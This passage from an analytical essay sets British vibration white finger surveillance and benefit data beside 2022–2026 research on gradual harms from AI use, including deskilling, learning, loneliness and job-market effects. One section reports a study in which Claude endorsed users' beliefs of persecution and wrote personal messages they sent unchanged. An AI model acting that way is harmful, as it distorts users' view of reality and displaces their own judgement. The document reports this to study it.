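*The Control of Vibration at Work Regulations 2005* (2005) require health surveillance for employees likely to reach the exposure action value, and for anyone else the employer's risk assessment shows to be at risk. The duty applies only if valid techniques exist for detecting the disease. Doctors still had no objective test for white finger in 2005, but surveillance can use a cruder method than a benefit scheme can, because a wrong result at the first step leads to another examination rather than a payment.

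HSE recommends five tiers of checks, which the Society of Occupational Medicine, a professional body, describes in SOM's *Vibration-related disease* (2025).

| Tier | Check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaire before the person starts work with vibration | Any positive answer leads to tier 3 |
| 2 | Questionnaire at least once a year, and ideally after six months for new starters | Any relevant symptom leads to tier 3 |
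| 3 | Examination by an occupational health nurse with training in HAVS | If the symptoms suggest HAVS, a doctor sees the worker |
| 4 | Diagnosis by an occupational physician with training in HAVS | The employer must act on the diagnosis |
| 5 | Measured tests of feeling, for doubtful or fast-moving cases | The results help the doctor to decide on a stage |

Suppose a grinder operator reports numb fingertips on his annual form, and the nurse who examines him suspects HAVS. Under HSE's guidance, he should then do work with little or no vibration until a doctor has seen him. If the doctor confirms the disease, the employer must have a qualified person explain the result to him, and must review the risk assessment and the measures for controlling vibration. The employer must also consider moving him to work without vibration, but is not required to move him.

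The employer must also arrange health reviews for other employees with similar exposure. This is perhaps the most valuable duty, because one worker's diagnosis can reveal a problem with a tool that twenty people use. According to HSE's *Providing health surveillance*, the employer must report a case to the authorities when a doctor confirms in writing that someone in a listed occupation has HAVS.

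Checks become more frequent once a worker reaches stage 2, but the whole sequence of checks depends on what he writes on the form. HSE's 2005 guidance recommended that a nurse examine people who had reported no symptoms for three years in a row, but the current guidance has dropped this recommendation. A worker who always answers "no" may therefore never have his hands examined.

### Why the checks miss people

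Workers have a good reason to answer "no". SOM advises doctors to grade stage 2 or 3 nerve damage as accurately as possible because the diagnosis can lead to redeployment or job loss. The trade magazine Building reports that construction workers may fear for their jobs if they admit to health problems. HSE tells employers to explain that surveillance is meant to keep people in work. That describes the aim fairly, but a small firm that only breaks concrete may have no other work to give an affected worker.

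Other workers report symptoms that doctors cannot confirm. Sweden often replaces every second medical check with a questionnaire once a worker has been in the system for six years. *Diagnostic test performance of screening questions for neurosensory hand-arm vibration injury* found that workers very often reported nerve symptoms, but their test results were not necessarily abnormal. Some of the questions were also ambiguous, and the study concluded that the form could not adequately replace an appointment with a doctor. Some of the mismatch may be due to the tests, which can miss early damage, but a questionnaire that flags many healthy workers also leads to unnecessary appointments.

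Many employers do not run the checks at all. HSE's *Uptake and quality of health surveillance for hand-arm vibration and noise exposure* describes a telephone survey of 632 companies in high-risk industries in 2009 and 2010. Of the 386 companies interviewed about vibration, 10 per cent provided health surveillance for it, rising to 18 per cent among those that seemed to be at higher risk. Some of the other 82 per cent may have kept exposure low enough not to need surveillance, and so may not have been breaking the law. Still, uptake was about the same as in 2004, the year before the regulations took effect, and was lowest in small firms.

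Having a programme also does not guarantee that it works. HSE's *Evaluation of proficiency in health surveillance for hand-arm vibration* notes concerns about the quality of the checks, which new training courses for doctors and nurses were meant to improve. HSE's *Feedback from the Health Surveillance Q&A session* reports that many participants at a later meeting wanted action against poor providers, and that HSE said it knew of the problem. According to *Understanding avoidance of medical surveillance for hand-arm vibrations in Sweden*, no research before 2026 had shown how many workers in Sweden attended their vibration check-ups.

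### Four counts of the same disease

The largest British estimate comes from a Medical Research Council postal survey in 1997–98, which also supplied Palmer and colleagues' figures on white fingers. HSE's *Hand arm vibration* gives 288,000 people with vibration white finger, of whom 33,000 were women. The Trades Union Congress's *Vibration White Finger information sheet* gives 301,000. The difference of less than 5 per cent hardly matters, because changing the definition of white finger could alter the survey's prevalence threefold.

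Benefit claims give a far smaller number, partly because they count new cases and the survey counted existing ones. If people live with white finger for 30 years on average and the total is stable, 288,000 existing cases imply roughly 9,600 new ones a year (288,000 / 30). There were 645 new benefit cases in 2005/06, about a fifteenth of that. The true gap was probably smaller, because the survey would have included people injured decades earlier, when more people worked in heavy industry. The benefit scheme also excludes mild cases by design.

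The scheme also misses severe cases. According to HSE, this is because self-employed people cannot claim, some workers do not know that their job caused the disease or that they can claim, and some used tools that are not on the official list. By 2005 a single disease generally had to cause about 14 per cent disablement before the scheme paid anything, although a claimant could add several smaller assessments together. The former miner whose white finger was assessed at 7 per cent would have received nothing for that alone.

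Women made up 11 per cent of the cases in the 1997–98 survey but only 0.2 per cent (5 of 2,430) of new benefit cases from 2016 to 2025. HSE thinks this is because fewer women have worked in the qualifying jobs. That is probably right, but it also shows how much the count depends on the list of jobs. The British list does not cover dental drills, yet dentists, dental hygienists and dental nurses were the largest group in a Swedish study of 370 women who sought compensation for vibration injuries.

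Employers' reports are a third source. Britain's railways reported 15 cases in the year to March 2026, the lowest figure since 2020–21, according to Atuokwu's *Occupational health factsheet*. But an employer can report a case only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so a firm that never checks its workers' hands will appear to have no disease. A company with good surveillance can therefore report more cases than one with worse conditions and no surveillance.

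In the 1990s former coal miners sued British Coal, the state-owned mining company, for negligence. The judges found that the company should have recognised the risk of white finger by 1973 and taken precautions in the mid-1970s, including warnings and medical checks. The Council refused benefit again in 1975, but it was looking for a test that would identify each case, while the courts were deciding what a large employer should have known.

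In 1999 the government, which had taken over British Coal's liabilities, set up a compensation scheme for the miners. About 170,000 people or their families claimed, which was over half the number of cases the survey had estimated for the whole country. The scheme paid out more than £1 billion. Claims are not confirmed cases, and solicitors were seeking out clients. However, the scheme also shows how many people may come forward when the payments are substantial and someone tells them they can claim.

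The litigation also damaged confidence in cold-water tests. Doctors had used them on large numbers of miners, and the results cast doubt on whether they were reliable enough for general use, according to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council. In 2003 a union of colliery officials took the government to the High Court over the version that assessors used for state benefit. The court concluded that a negative result had no diagnostic value, and the government stopped using the test. Some miners had presumably lost their claims because of a negative result.

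### Has the disease declined?

Benefit for carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a trapped nerve in the wrist causes numbness and tingling, is a useful comparison. It covers cases caused by vibrating tools and cases caused by repeated bending of the wrist, and HSE cannot separate the two.

| Year | New benefit cases of HAVS | New benefit cases of carpal tunnel syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,210 | 475 |
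| 2012 | 635 | 295 |
| 2014 | 610 | 220 |
| 2016 | 455 | 240 |
| 2018 | 180 | 145 |
| 2020 | 80 | 40 |
| 2021 | 300 | 165 |
| 2023 | 215 | 115 |
| 2025 | 205 | 105 |

New HAVS cases fell by 83 per cent between 2010 and 2025, but 2010 may be a misleading starting point. There were only 510 cases in 2006/07, when the scheme did not cover nerve damage, and the wider definition probably explains part of the rise that followed. A man whose hands had been numb since 1990 could now claim for the first time. With a backlog of such people, the figures would rise for a few years and then fall, even if nothing had changed at work. Measured from 2006/07, the fall is 60 per cent, which is still large, especially since the 2025 figure includes nerve damage and the 2006/07 figure does not.

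The regulations cannot explain the start of the decline, because they took effect only in July 2005 and HSE reports that new cases had already fallen significantly over the ten years to 2006/07. They could have contributed later, but white finger takes years to develop even at the legal limit, so we would expect the benefit to appear gradually and still to be growing. Instead, the annual figure has stayed between 180 and 300 since 2018, apart from a dip in 2020 that probably reflects the pandemic. Low uptake of health surveillance is another reason to doubt that the regulations transformed most workplaces.

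Safer tools are a plausible cause, since large falls in white finger followed better saws and shorter hours in Finland and Japan. However, carpal tunnel cases in Britain fell by 78 per cent over the same 15 years, almost as much as HAVS. Carpal tunnel syndrome can also come from repeated wrist movements, which lower-vibration tools don't prevent. If many of the cases came from those movements, something besides lower vibration must have reduced both counts, such as fewer people in heavy manual jobs or fewer people claiming. If nearly all of them came from vibration, the comparison is of little use in identifying the cause.

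The decline of coal mining probably contributed a great deal to the fall in new cases. Between 2004 and 2006 the industry group that includes mining had 21.9 new cases a year per 100,000 employees, compared with 7.6 in manufacturing and 7.3 in construction. If many claimants were former miners, dividing by current employees would exaggerate the risk to people still at work. New cases across Britain fell from 635 in 2015 to 270 in 2017. The country's last deep coal mine closed in December 2015, but it employed only a few hundred people by then. A more likely explanation for the fall is that most of the much larger mining workforce of earlier decades had already claimed or died.

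Fewer claims could produce the same pattern without any improvement in health. The miners' litigation gave people a reason to have their hands examined, and they had less reason to do so once the scheme closed to new applicants. To test this, we would need to know how many people claimed each year, how many the assessors refused, and how many people worked with vibrating tools.

Serious vibration injury is probably rarer in Britain than it was in the 1990s, mainly because fewer people do the most dangerous work. The figures provide little evidence about how much the regulations helped. Sending the 1997–98 survey questions to a new random sample would be a far better test than another year of data on benefit claims.

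### Tools that hardly anyone has studied

A benefit count can also look low because the scheme covers only listed jobs, and no doctor assesses a claimant whose job is not on the list. The list dates from 1981 and has barely changed, although HSE's guidance to employers names other tools as likely sources of vibration, including hedge trimmers and powered mowers.

For many tools there is little or no research that could satisfy the Council's doubling rule. A strimmer or hedge trimmer vibrates at about 7 m/s², the same as a typical modern chain saw. In one British survey, about 30 per cent of gardeners reported white fingers in the cold. But only 35 gardeners took part, and only 14 per cent of all recipients returned the questionnaire, so those with symptoms may have been more likely to reply. A study of 168 grass cutters in Malaysia found that white finger was 3.6 times as common with high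 exposure as with low exposure. The plausible range was 1.4 to 9.4, so the true figure could be below the Council's threshold of two.

Surgeons have similar problems. Researchers tested battery-powered bone saws on cadavers and measured vibration of 11.3 m/s², enough to reach the action value in 23 minutes. Another team compared questionnaires from 891 orthopaedic surgeons and 663 gynaecologists, a sensible control group because they also do delicate work with their hands. The orthopaedic surgeons reported more numbness, tingling and trouble with dexterity. The two groups differed too much in other ways for the researchers to compare white fingers.

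The Council doubts that enough evidence will ever appear for many such jobs, so in its 2023 review it looked for a way to do without it. One idea was to calculate whether a claimant's exposure was as harmful as that of workers already on the list. The claimant would name his tools and daily hours, an official would work out his A(8), and a simplified version of the ISO formula would give the years of exposure he needed to qualify:

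years ≈ 30 / A(8).

If a gardener says he uses a strimmer at 7 m/s² for two hours a day, his calculated A(8) is 7 × √(2 / 8) = 3.5 m/s², and he would qualify after about 8.6 years. But researchers who checked workers' estimates of their own exposure time found that they were typically too high by a factor of 2.5. If the gardener's estimate is too high by the same factor, he uses the strimmer for only 48 minutes a day. His A(8) is then 2.2 m/s², which is below the action value, and he would need about 13.6 years to qualify. His employer's estimate may also be wrong, because employers tend to underestimate the time.

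Officials and outside experts told the Council that the method would be too hard to use. It also did not cover people with nerve damage alone, because no formula exists for them. The Council chose a simpler approach and asked experts which tools were dangerous enough to add. The new list it recommended covers most powered tools that people hold, guide or feed by hand, including strimmers, hedge trimmers and floor polishers.

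Under this proposal the gardener would at least get a medical assessment. But the scheme would presume that work had caused the disease only if the tool or job was on the old list, for which studies had shown a doubling of risk. For a strimmer, someone would still have to show that vibration had caused the gardener's white fingers, much the same problem that had stopped the Council in 1975.

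## 2022 to 2026: studies of whether AI use harms people gradually

The air hammer took about fifteen years to spread through the stone mills of one Indiana district. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used it every week, up from 900 million in February, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), which cites Bloomberg and OpenAI. ChatGPT reached a billion users in less than four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook (The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Google's assistant, Gemini, had 950 million monthly users by July (PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*), though many people presumably use both.

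OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that users turn to ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, as time goes on. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that among Americans who use it for work, decisions account for 21.6 per cent of requests, and advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent in a year. Even a rare harm could affect many people. If weekly use of ChatGPT injured one user in a thousand, there would be 1.2 million cases.

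Long-term evidence is scarce, partly because nobody has used ChatGPT for much more than four years. Its weekly users grew by 300 million between February and December 2026, so probably at least a quarter of December's users had been regular users for less than a year. Edsall had the same difficulty with the air hammer in 1918. Long studies are also expensive, and AI tutors can become outdated before researchers publish anything useful about them, as *StudentBench* (2026) points out. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found no study that linked, on any meaningful scale, people's use of a general AI assistant to their own later unaided performance.

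Nearly all the research concerns people's own use of AI (*personal AI exposure*). The effects of AI used by institutions and other people (*ambient AI exposure*) are much harder to study in a trial.

### Do experienced doctors lose a skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

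Before the change, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients, compared with 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Missing adenomas is a more serious outcome than a low test score, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer.

However, the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI in the first period. Trials had suggested that such systems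 raise detection by about eight percentage points. The lower rate could mean that these doctors had become worse even with AI help, or that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, but it could also be due to chance.

The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. This may partly reflect chance, since an unusually good three months is usually followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

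Some doctors accepted the result but disagreed about what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. But a doctor who shifts attention this way will still miss growths when the system is off. Budzyń and colleagues wrote in reply to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the matter.

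Two other studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

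The experienced doctors' adjusted odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish one (0.69) therefore seems unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

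Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But doctors usually improve with practice, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it could have missed AI use slowing that improvement.

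A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse.

### Learning with AI help

Unlike experienced doctors, students may never acquire a skill, because AI does the practice for them. Researchers can test this with randomised trials, and the results depend heavily on how people use the AI.

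*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

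Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people in total for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, some participants could ask an AI system for help with 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, which the researchers took as a sign that they gave up more easily.

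This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak students in the AI group could reach that threshold by copying answers. In the second trial, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after people lost access to AI.

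The second trial is therefore the better guide, and its effect is fairly small. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so some may have been unwilling to work on the problems rather than unable to solve them. They also did the final problems right after losing access to the AI, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed about half of them to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).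 Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody broke the rules of the second test.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a group ahead of about 58 per cent of it. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors rather than ordinary chatbots. *StudentBench* found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test. However, it had no group that practised alone and did not check whether the gains lasted.

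These results conflict less than they seem to. In the second fractions trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers. They did worse than the control group on the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Of the undergraduates who used AI, 61 per cent used it only to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations. Those who had it do the work for them submitted much better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because it probably included only about seven such students.

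Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steered some people towards using AI as a tutor. This raised later test scores in four of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes identified. People who choose to ask AI for answers may be less motivated to begin with, but random assignment means this can't explain the results. How people use AI may also affect what they learn at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. In another study, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not.

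### Eleven quarters of mathematics homework

The longest record of learning comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million of its learning sessions from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In a separate placement test, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

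The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students had got 60 per cent right before, they would get about 53 per cent right after the fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent. A change in teaching or in the ability of new students could explain a fall in both kinds of test, but not a fall in one and a rise in the other. If students used AI whenever they could and learned less as a result, that would explain both results.

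Nobody observed whether a student used AI, and the placement tests and the homework data came from different students. The fall of 25 per cent is an estimate, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 per cent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

The effect grew over almost three years, probably because more students were using AI, rather than because damage was building up in each student as it would in a slow-onset harm. If ten per cent of a class copied homework from AI in 2023 and half did in 2025, the average would keep falling even if each student who copied lost the same amount in the first term.

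### Memory and mental effort

The most widely discussed study of AI and thinking is Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Liu and colleagues count it among studies limited by small samples. Only 18 people returned for the last session, when they switched methods.

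The result is also hard to interpret, because we would expect people to put less effort into a task when a machine does part of it, just as someone with a calculator does less arithmetic. That would be a harm only if they later thought less well without the machine. For the same reason, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that people's reports of thinking less hard with AI do not show that they lost a skill. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which AI helped people while they were using it and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

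*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested memory more directly. Of 55 programming students, 29 used ChatGPT and 26 did not. On a quiz about their work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the others 53 per cent. The gap was about the same 48 hours later, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had initially taken in less, rather than forgotten faster. At that point, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

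On one task the students without AI worked for nearly twice as long, which may explain much of the difference. Programmers also seldom need to recite code, though forgetting it matters more if they have to repair it later and no longer understand how it works.

### Loneliness and dependence

People also turn to chatbots for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran together. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, according to *Investigating Affective Use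 and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so this pattern does not establish a dose-response relation. Lonely people may have talked for longer. Fang and colleagues note that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

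There is also evidence of benefits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and some in which chatbots may have helped prevent suicide. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that in studies of Replika, a companion app, many users described it as a friend that gave them emotional support, though some became strongly dependent on it. Some users of companion chatbots reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

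It is unclear whether to count such a person as harmed. Most people depend emotionally on someone, and we do not usually call that an injury. Dependence on an app is riskier in at least one respect, because a company can change or withdraw the app overnight. Some Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when this happened. We would have a stronger reason to call the dependence a harm if it led people to gradually give up human friendships they would otherwise have kept. Researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users for years to find out.

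### Advice and independent judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for cases that risked distorting a user's picture of reality or leading them to judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote a sensitive personal message in full, and the user appeared to send it unchanged.

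Severe examples occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater risk, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to look for this harm.

A rate per conversation can make a risk to people look smaller than it is. Suppose the rate were one in a thousand and someone had ten conversations a week. Over a year, or 520 conversations, the chance of at least one severe example would be 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41 per cent. This assumes that everyone has the same risk, but a person who asks only about spreadsheets probably has almost none, while someone who discusses a failing marriage every night has much more.

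The study measured the potential for harm and did not follow users to see whether they made worse decisions. The rise over time also does not show that AI was changing anyone, because more people may have begun to ask personal questions, or newer versions of Claude may have behaved differently.

A smaller study by Rani and colleagues did follow people, for four weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that AI helped them judge claims more accurately at the time, but that their unaided accuracy on new claims immediately afterwards fell from week to week. Their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. *Verification Learning Theory* notes that the study had no comparison group. People who judged claims for four weeks without AI might also have become bored and careless.

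### How a short trial can miss a slow harm

Each of these studies would probably have missed a harm that takes years to appear. To see why, suppose that AI use causes a lasting injury with a median latent period of five years, meaning that half of the people who will ever develop it do so within that time. Nobody knows whether such an injury exists, and the five-year figure is invented, but many vibration injuries take at least that long to appear.

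Some people will develop the injury sooner than others. A common way to describe such delays is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the latent period follows a bell curve. With a spread of 0.7, about two thirds of cases appear between two and a half and ten years. The share of eventual cases that have appeared after *t* years is

share = Φ(ln(*t* / 5) / 0.7),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. After one year, ln(1 / 5) / 0.7 = −2.3, and only about 1 per cent of the curve lies below that point.

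| Time since first use | Share of eventual cases that have appeared | Example of this length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | About 1 in a billion | Fang and colleagues |
| 3 months | About 1 in 100,000 | Budzyń and colleagues |
| 1 year | 1% | |
| 3 years | 23% | Okumura and colleagues |
| 4 years | 37% | ChatGPT's release to late 2026 |
| 10 years | 84% | |

A hypothetical trial has 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, and 200 of the users will eventually be injured, which is a very serious harm. After four weeks almost certainly none of them would have been injured yet, and after a year about two would. If 5 per cent of each group had the same problem for other reasons, the researchers would be comparing about 52 cases with 50. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about ten, so they would reasonably conclude that they had found no effect.

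The result depends on the assumed delay. With a median of six months, which is closer to the delay in the quickest vibration cases, a one-year study would detect 84 per cent of cases, but a four-week study would detect only 0.4 per cent. Extending a trial from a month to a year would therefore be well worthwhile, even if it could not rule out the slowest harms.

The four-year row applies only to people who have used ChatGPT since its release. Most users started later, so the row does not mean that 37 per cent of any such injuries have already appeared.

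### Early effects that fade

A short trial can also exaggerate a harm. If people's accuracy falls by two points in four weeks, the same rate would give a fall of 26 points in a year, but people may adapt long before then. They may learn when to ignore the AI, or notice that they are getting worse and practise more. In the fractions trials, people who had just lost their assistant had only three problems in which to adjust, and they might have caught up after twenty more.

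Benefits can fade in the same way. The undergraduates' advantage from AI was about half as large after a week, although the study was too small to establish that it had shrunk. A trial that ended on the first day would have made AI look more beneficial.

The technology also changes during a long study. In 1978, stonecutters in Indiana still used air hammers of the same design as in 1918, so a man examined after thirty years had used much the same tool throughout. Someone who began using ChatGPT in 2022 has since used several quite different systems under that name. If their writing is worse in 2032, it may be impossible to tell which system caused the decline, or whether the current one would have the same effect on a new user.

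### Which findings are harms?

The clearest measured harm is that students learn less when AI supplies the answers. Randomised trials show that this can happen, and the ALEKS data suggest that it has happened on a large scale. It is a real loss to a student who fails an exam or has to repeat a course as a result. But it may be reversible, since a student who failed to learn fractions while using AI can presumably still learn them later, whereas an injured nerve hardly recovers.

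A missed adenoma is also a harm to the patient, but it is uncertain whether AI caused the Polish doctors to miss any. Weaker brain connectivity, higher dependence scores and riskier conversations could be early signs of injury, or they could be temporary, like tingling after a shift that goes away by morning.

To find out which, researchers would have to examine the same people again some years later. Nobody did this with Edsall's stonecutters. The 981 people in the chatbot trial would be a good group to start with.

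## 2022 to 2026: gradual harm to society where no victim can be named

Studies of people's own AI use can test individuals, such as students sitting an exam. Some possible harms to society cannot be studied that way. In some cases, nobody can tell the people harmed from those who had ordinary bad luck. In others, the loss falls on something people share, such as the variety of ideas in circulation, even though each person may be better off.

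### How a slight disadvantage costs people jobs

Suppose many employers use the same AI tool to rank job applicants, and it places graduates of little-known colleges slightly lower than they deserve. This cuts their chance of an interview from 5 to 4.5 per cent per application, and one interview in twenty leads to an offer. These figures are invented but plausible. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications in roughly a year and got about 19 interviews and no offers.

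The chance of getting no offer from 450 applications is

without the tool: (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)⁴⁵⁰ = 32.4 per cent;

with the tool: (1 − 0.045 × 0.05)⁴⁵⁰ = 36.3 per cent.

Among 1,000 such graduates, 363 would get no offer with the tool in use, compared with 324 without it. The tool would have left 39 people without an offer, but none of the 363 could show that she was one of the 39. Each graduate would expect about 20 interviews instead of 22 or 23, and luck alone often changes that number by four or five. The relative risk is 1.12, so the probability that the tool caused a given graduate's failure to get an offer is about 11 per cent. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's doubling rule requires more than 50 per cent.

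Other applicants presumably got those jobs, so total employment would not change. The harm is that the same group keeps losing for no good reason because the employers share a tool. If each employer used its own method, one might underrate an applicant and the next overrate her. Chatham House, a London policy institute, warns that AI designed to broaden people's ambitions by matching them to jobs may narrow those ambitions instead.

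Researchers could detect this harm without identifying its victims. They could send employers pairs of applications that were identical except for the college, but they would need about 28,000 pairs to have a good chance of detecting such a small gap. Inspecting the tool's scores would be far easier, because the scores would differ even when both applications had the same outcome.

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, makes a broader argument about people in this position. Teo takes the term "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice and applies it to gradual damage at three levels. First, human rights are supposed to let individuals hold powerful organisations to account, but people increasingly cannot understand what an AI system did to them or find anyone to answer for it. Second, AI undermines the reasons for having particular rights,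 such as privacy and freedom of thought. Third, even a broad idea of human dignity, on which those rights rest, does not deal with the new problems.

The first step fits the ranking tool well, since the graduate probably does not know that it marked her down. But a remedy need not depend on her complaint, because a regulator could inspect the tool, just as British officials came to accept evidence about groups of workers when no individual could prove his case. This suggests that the fault lies in how governments enforce rights rather than in the rights themselves. Teo also calls for a new model of accountability, so the disagreement is partly about how fundamental the problem is. Teo's argument is conceptual, and the paper gives no estimate of how many people have lost a remedy.

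### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of a gradual effect on society concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed monthly records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

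The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The falls were largest in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired by these companies and do not appear in their records. A count of all jobs would have missed them too, because total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

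Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as a description, not as proof that AI was the cause. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey, an estimate whose plausible range includes zero. The ADP sample over-represents large firms and people in exposed occupations. The sixfold difference between the two estimates is a good reason not to apply the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans.

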